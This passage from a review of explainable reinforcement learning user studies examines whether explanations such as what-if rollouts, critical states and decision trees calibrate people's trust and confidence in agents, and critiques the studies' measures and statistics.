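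People were also confident more often with clips, which offset part of the benefit. Accuracy rose from 22.5% with saliency maps to 53.0% with clips, but the number of confident mistakes fell only from 143 to 117. A developer who acts on an answer only when sure of it would therefore make fewer mistakes with clips than with maps, but the drop would be much smaller than one would expect from the accuracy scores.

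Overconfidence was worst with the one-line description of the agent's next action. People who saw it made 159 confident mistakes, and they were right in only 10 of the 48 cases where they were very confident. Perhaps they assumed the description was informative because it was short and clear.

In the highway experiment by Amitai and colleagues, participants' average confidence did not rise even when an explanation made them much more accurate. They used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate their confidence in each comparison of the agent's rewards.

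| Explanation | Share right, study 1 | Confidence, study 1 | Share right, study 2 | Confidence, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COViz | 0.42 | 4.04 | 0.40 | 3.93 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 3.80 | 0.48 | 4.02 |
| Both together | 0.64 | 4.03 | 0.63 | 3.83 |

None of the differences in confidence was significant. In study 1, people who saw only the what-if rollouts were as confident as people who also saw the reward bars, although they got 58% of the comparisons wrong, compared with 36% for the other group. Each participant saw only one type of explanation, so they could not tell that anything was missing. In study 2, participants tried all three types and were, if anything, slightly less confident with the combination that helped them most.

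Satisfaction was no better a guide to accuracy. The group in study 1 that saw only the agent's own driving got 31% of the comparisons right and gave the highest satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7. The difference in satisfaction wasn't significant either.

These averages don't show whether people were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones. To find out, Amitai and colleagues would need to calculate accuracy separately for each level of confidence, as Towers and colleagues did. People who saw the combination could have been as confident on average as the others but better at recognising which of their answers might be wrong.

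### Trust questionnaires about losing and failing agents

Madumal and colleagues expected that people who understood their StarCraft agent better would trust it more. After the prediction test, participants used four items from the scale by Hoffman and colleagues to rate how confident they felt in the agent, how predictable and reliable it was, and how safe they felt relying on it. Average ratings were higher with causal explanations, but none of the differences was significant.

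Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before their trust increases, or that the agent is "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent played poorly, the lack of an effect could be a good sign, because people would have understood the agent better without being persuaded to trust it. The experiment can't settle this because it used only one agent and didn't compare the trust ratings with how well the agent played.

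People given the simpler causal explanations did have good reason to rate the agent as more predictable, because they had predicted its actions better than people who only watched it play. With 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest increase in that rating. The scale is also meant for people with considerable experience of the system, and these participants had seen a few minutes of footage in a session of about 40 minutes.

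In a study by Singh and colleagues, participants who saw generated pictures of how the agent expected the kitchen to look gave higher trust ratings than those who didn't (p ≈ 0.034). They did so even though they had watched the agent fail to make coffee properly in all four scenarios.

Whether this is a good result depends on what participants thought they were rating. The satisfaction questions were about the "Error Reports", which explained each failure. The trust questions came from a 2023 version of the scale by Hoffman and colleagues, and Singh and colleagues quote only one of them, "I am wary of the tool". Their hypothesis is about trust in the agent, but the paper doesn't make clear whether participants took "the tool" to mean the agent or the report.

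The increase was deserved if participants were rating the report, since the pictures had made the causes of failure much easier to identify. It is harder to defend if they were rating the agent, because the pictures showed that moving or removing one object was enough to make it fail. A participant might reasonably have concluded that the agent works well as long as the kitchen stays the same. That would justify trusting the agent more in the original kitchen and less in a changed one, but participants couldn't record both in a single overall rating.

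### What-if scenarios with red and green borders

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) studied an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to hide and wait for enemies to pass. But when the researchers removed a single enemy, which should have made the game easier, the agent played significantly worse on average. It had apparently learned to use the enemies' positions as a signal for what to do next.

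Their interface showed the live game beside a graph, a written interpretation of the graph, and a set of "What If" scenarios. The graph tracked two quantities. One was the gap between the reward the agent expected and the reward it went on to collect, added up over the rest of the game:

error = Σ |Q(s, a) − V(s)|

Here V is the actual discounted reward from each state onwards. In the muddy gridworld, an agent that wrongly models the mud as dry predicts 7 points from the starting square but collects 2. Its later predictions are correct, so its total error is 5. The other quantity was the distance, measured inside the agent's neural network, between the present state and the most similar state from training. A small error in an unfamiliar state suggests that the agent can generalise, but in a familiar state it proves little. A program can calculate the error only after the game is over, which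 is a practical drawback.

To create the what-if scenarios, the program changed the current state by adding a line to the grid, marking a line as already travelled, or moving the player. It then worked out how well the agent would do from there. Participants saw a green border if the agent would score more than 75% of its usual average and a red border if it would score less, but they did not watch the rollouts.

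This rule compares each agent's score only with its own usual score. An agent that usually scores 40 points and would score 32 after a change gets a green border, while one that usually scores 200 and would score 140 gets a red one. The colour shows whether the agent copes with the change, but a viewer could easily take it as a sign of how well the agent plays.

The study had eighteen participants in two groups. Both groups watched three agents play, but only one had the full interface. That group also received about 15 minutes of training, while the other received less than five.

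| Average rating out of 5 | With explanations | Without | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.60 | 0.058 |
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | 0.03 |

The paper's abstract reports a statistically significant increase in trust, but this contradicts its results, which give a p-value of 0.058. That value is consistent with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12.

The increase would be hard to interpret even if it were significant. The eight trust questions covered whether people understood the agent, whether it was reliable, whether they could judge when to trust it, and whether they trusted the user interface, so a better display could raise the average without making anyone trust the agent more. The acceptance questions were all about the interface, such as whether it would help a person understand how the agent performs in different conditions. The comparison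 group's interface showed little besides the game, so low ratings from that group are unsurprising.

Given what the researchers knew about the agent, it would have been better if participants had trusted it less in altered games. Druce and colleagues trained the three agents on different versions of Amidar, so the agents may well have deserved different amounts of trust, but the paper reports one average for all three. Participants also looked at 36 still frames and predicted how each agent would perform. This task came much closer to testing whether they knew when to rely on an agent. The group with explanations did only slightly better, a result Druce and colleagues call inconclusive.

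### When people would take over from a policy

Huang and colleagues asked people when they would take control away from a policy. They did this after showing people how the policy acts in its critical states, where the choice of action matters most. For policies with Q-values, they measure this by how far the best action exceeds the average:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)

The square directly above the mud has the largest gap on the muddy gridworld's usual route, at 7 − 4.67 = 2.33, and HIGHLIGHTS picks the same square. Frost and colleagues later used critical-state clips as one of the alternatives to their what-if clips.

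The first experiment used Pong and had 72 participants in six groups. One group learned only that the policy wins 95% of the time. The others saw sets of critical states that the researchers had assembled by hand, and four of these sets contained an error. Seeing the policy take a wrong action in a critical state appropriately lowered people's trust. They rated the policy much lower on all three questions (trust, deployment and whether it needed help) than when every state was correct (p < 0.0001).

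Subtler errors had less effect. Leaving out a critical state, which suggests that the policy doesn't recognise a danger, did not significantly lower the ratings. People were also too willing to take over. Almost half of those who had seen only correct behaviour would have done so at a critical moment, although they had watched the policy handle a similar one.

In the second experiment, 60 people judged two trained policies for steering a car along a simulated highway. The better policy crashed about once every 700 steps. The worse one crashed about once every 640 and failed in some simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. A third of the participants saw ten critical states for each policy, a third saw random states, and a third watched a one-minute rollout of each policy's ordinary driving. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations,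 seven of them critical.

People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. Across the three groups, how well people distinguished the policies depended on what they had seen (p = 0.005). Scores on the trust questionnaire differed in the same direction, but not significantly, so a study using only the questionnaire would have missed the effect.

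The p-value of 0.005 is probably too small, because the analysis did not account for some people distinguishing the policies more sharply than others. It used 840 ratings from 60 people (two policies in seven situations each) and did account for some people being readier than others to take over. The choices were also hypothetical, since participants did not have to take the wheel or face the consequences of a crash.

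Still, this is a better test of calibration than any of the questionnaires, because the researchers knew which policy deserved more trust. The worse policy failed in two of the seven critical situations, so a person with well-calibrated trust would take over in those two and mostly leave it alone in the others. But Huang and colleagues tested all seven together, so their result shows that people could tell which policy was worse, not that they knew when it would fail. What-if rollouts might help with that, but nobody has tried them in this test.

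### Rating trust without a standard

The method section of *ReShap* describes a "Trust Calibration Task" in which participants rate their trust in agents shown in paired clips, where the agents follow either the original policy or a readable version of it.

The account of the experiment describes a different procedure. Fifty people used a decision tree to work out which action it would choose in four Ms. Pac-Man situations, then gave the tree one overall trust rating. The tree's inputs were unexplained numbers, such as 6,909.615 for "Feature 2". A person can follow such a tree correctly and still have little idea whether its decisions are good.

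Neither procedure compares the ratings with how much trust the policies deserve, so neither measures calibration.

The researchers already had most of what they needed for a proper test of trust calibration. In Ms. Pac-Man, the decision tree earned almost the same reward as the policy it imitated, so people with well-calibrated trust should rate clips of the two about equally. People who can't tell good play from bad would also rate them equally, so the test needs a worse policy for comparison. The researchers had also built a readable policy with linear regression, which kept only 64% of the original's reward. If people who didn't know which policy they were watching rated that one lower, their trust would be following the quality of play. Showing what-if rollouts to half of them beforehand would then reveal whether rollouts widen the gap between the ratings or just raise all of them.
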